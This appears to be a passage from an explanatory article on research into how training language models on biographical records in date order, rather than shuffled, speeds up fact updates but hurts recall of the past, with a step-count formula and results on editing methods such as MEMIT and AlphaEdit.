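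Researchers invented 25,000 people (more for the larger models) and gave each one 1,000 short biographical records dated from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays and birthplaces never changed, while employers changed about ten times. The researchers trained models with 110, 350 or 682 million parameters, some on each person's records in date order and others on the same records shuffled. They then trained each model on one new fact at a time, such as a new employer, and counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one.

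Models trained in date order needed 27 to 58% fewer steps to update than models trained on shuffled data. Among the largest models trained without years in the text, the median number of steps to replace a fact was 49 for those trained in date order and 118 for the shuffled ones. However, the models trained in date order were worse at recalling the past. They usually gave the wrong answer when asked who someone worked for in 2005, while the shuffled models did well on every period.

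This happens because the year is nearly useless to a model trained on the records in date order. Consecutive records of the same person agree 99% of the time, so the model can do well by repeating the latest answer. After shuffling, they agree only about 20% of the time, so the model has to learn which answer belongs to which year. Adding dates to the text therefore helps a model keep facts from different years apart only if the order of the text makes the dates useful for predicting the answer.

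Zhao and Zhu also derived a formula for the number of steps:

*N* = *D* / (*η* · *A* · *g*)

*D* is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the old and new answers, *η* is the learning rate, *g* measures how strongly the parameters respond to the new fact at the first step, and *A* is a constant fitted to the data. Across 18 combinations of model size and training text, the predicted and observed numbers of steps had a correlation of 0.91. The formula predicts the ranking better than the exact savings. For the smallest models with dated text, training in date order made the gap 3% larger and the response about twice as strong, which implies about half as many steps. The actual medians were 53 steps after training in date order and 73 otherwise.

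Zhao and Zhu avoided most of the trade-off by shuffling the older records and leaving only the recent years in date order. Their model answered questions about both periods well, and it needed 16 to 44% fewer steps per update than a model trained on fully shuffled records. They then continued pretraining Google's finished Gemma 2 9B model on records in this mixed order. A copy trained on the same records in fully shuffled order needed 1.8 times as many steps to change a fact.

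Most of these tests used records that repeat every fact many times in the same few sentence patterns. Web pages rarely state facts so regularly, and they often have no reliable date.

### Editing single facts

Researchers have also developed methods for changing one fact at a time, by finding the parameters that matter most for a statement and rewriting them. Zhao and Zhu ran four of these methods on their 110-million-parameter models. Leaving the recent years in date order reduced the computation per edit by up to 46% with a method called MEMIT, and reduced damage to facts about other people by up to 63% with one called AlphaEdit. The experiment compared two ways of preparing a model for editing and did not test editing against continued pretraining. The evidence from real facts is less encouraging. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *DyKnow*, which found that the editing methods of the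 time did not make models less outdated. Editing also requires someone to know which fact has changed, so it can't repair the gradual shifts in words and subjects that caused most of the stale model's loss on news in 2021.
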